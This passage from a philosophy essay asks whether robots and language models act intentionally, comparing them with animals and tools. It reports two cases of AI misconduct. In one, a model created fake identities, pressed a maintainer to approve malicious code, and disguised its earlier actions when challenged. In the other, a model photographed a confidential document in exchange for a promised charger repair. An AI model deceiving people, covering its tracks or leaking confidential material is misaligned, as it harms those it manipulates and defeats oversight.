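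The comparison is less convincing for a robot than for an arm. An octopus and its arm share one body and one life, whereas the person who instructed the robot can go home while it is still searching. A shepherd also works through a sheepdog, but the dog acts as well. Two agents can contribute to the same result, so the robot may have acted even though somebody used it.

It is also hard to treat a system as an instrument when it takes steps that nobody chose. Fourie describes a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The testers had set the goal, but it would be odd to say that they carried out this deception through the model. The model seems to have picked these steps because they led towards a goal. This distinguishes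 it from a runaway car, which a defender of the tool view might cite as an instrument that also does things its driver never chose.

### The robot that talks and the cat that doesn't

O'Brien's cat has stopped stalking the pigeon and is watching the dog, but she cannot answer Anscombe's question by saying why she stopped. This may show that she does not act intentionally in the strong sense, but it is no reason to deny that she acts. She guides her own movements, and she needs food and safety whether or not anyone wants her to have them.

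The butter robot can put reasons into words but has no comparable needs. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that every animal that can plan rationally can also start to act, whereas a language model can analyze a problem in detail and do nothing about it. The paper concludes that the link between planning and starting to act is an accident of evolution, not part of what it is to respond to reasons.

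This may be right about reasoning, but intentional action is a kind of action. If a robot's goals or lack of needs prevent it from acting at all, its movements cannot be intentional, whatever the explanation. If they do not prevent it from acting, and the hunting robot acts when it turns to follow a mouse, then the butter robot probably acts too. Whether it acts intentionally would then depend on whether its reasons and plans really produce what it does.

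Having a reason for a movement is also different from being able to control it. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for a robot dog to retrieve a beach ball. The model completed four preliminary tasks, including connecting to the dog's sensors, in under ten minutes. The faster of two human teams had taken three hours the year before. The model's program could get the dog behind the ball but controlled the pushes too poorly to bring the ball back. The human teams' programs also failed, but when the volunteers steered by hand, they learned to see where each push had sent the ball and adjust the next. A kitten playing with a ball makes similar corrections without using words.

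Sharrock and colleagues also gave their robot something resembling a need. They let its battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on somebody's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. Testing whether the low battery made a difference would require making the same request when the battery was full. If the model agreed only when the charge was low, the battery would be influencing its choices. Even then, the model might be following a pattern from stories about robots running out of power, whereas the cat's fear of the dog does not depend on having heard stories about dogs.
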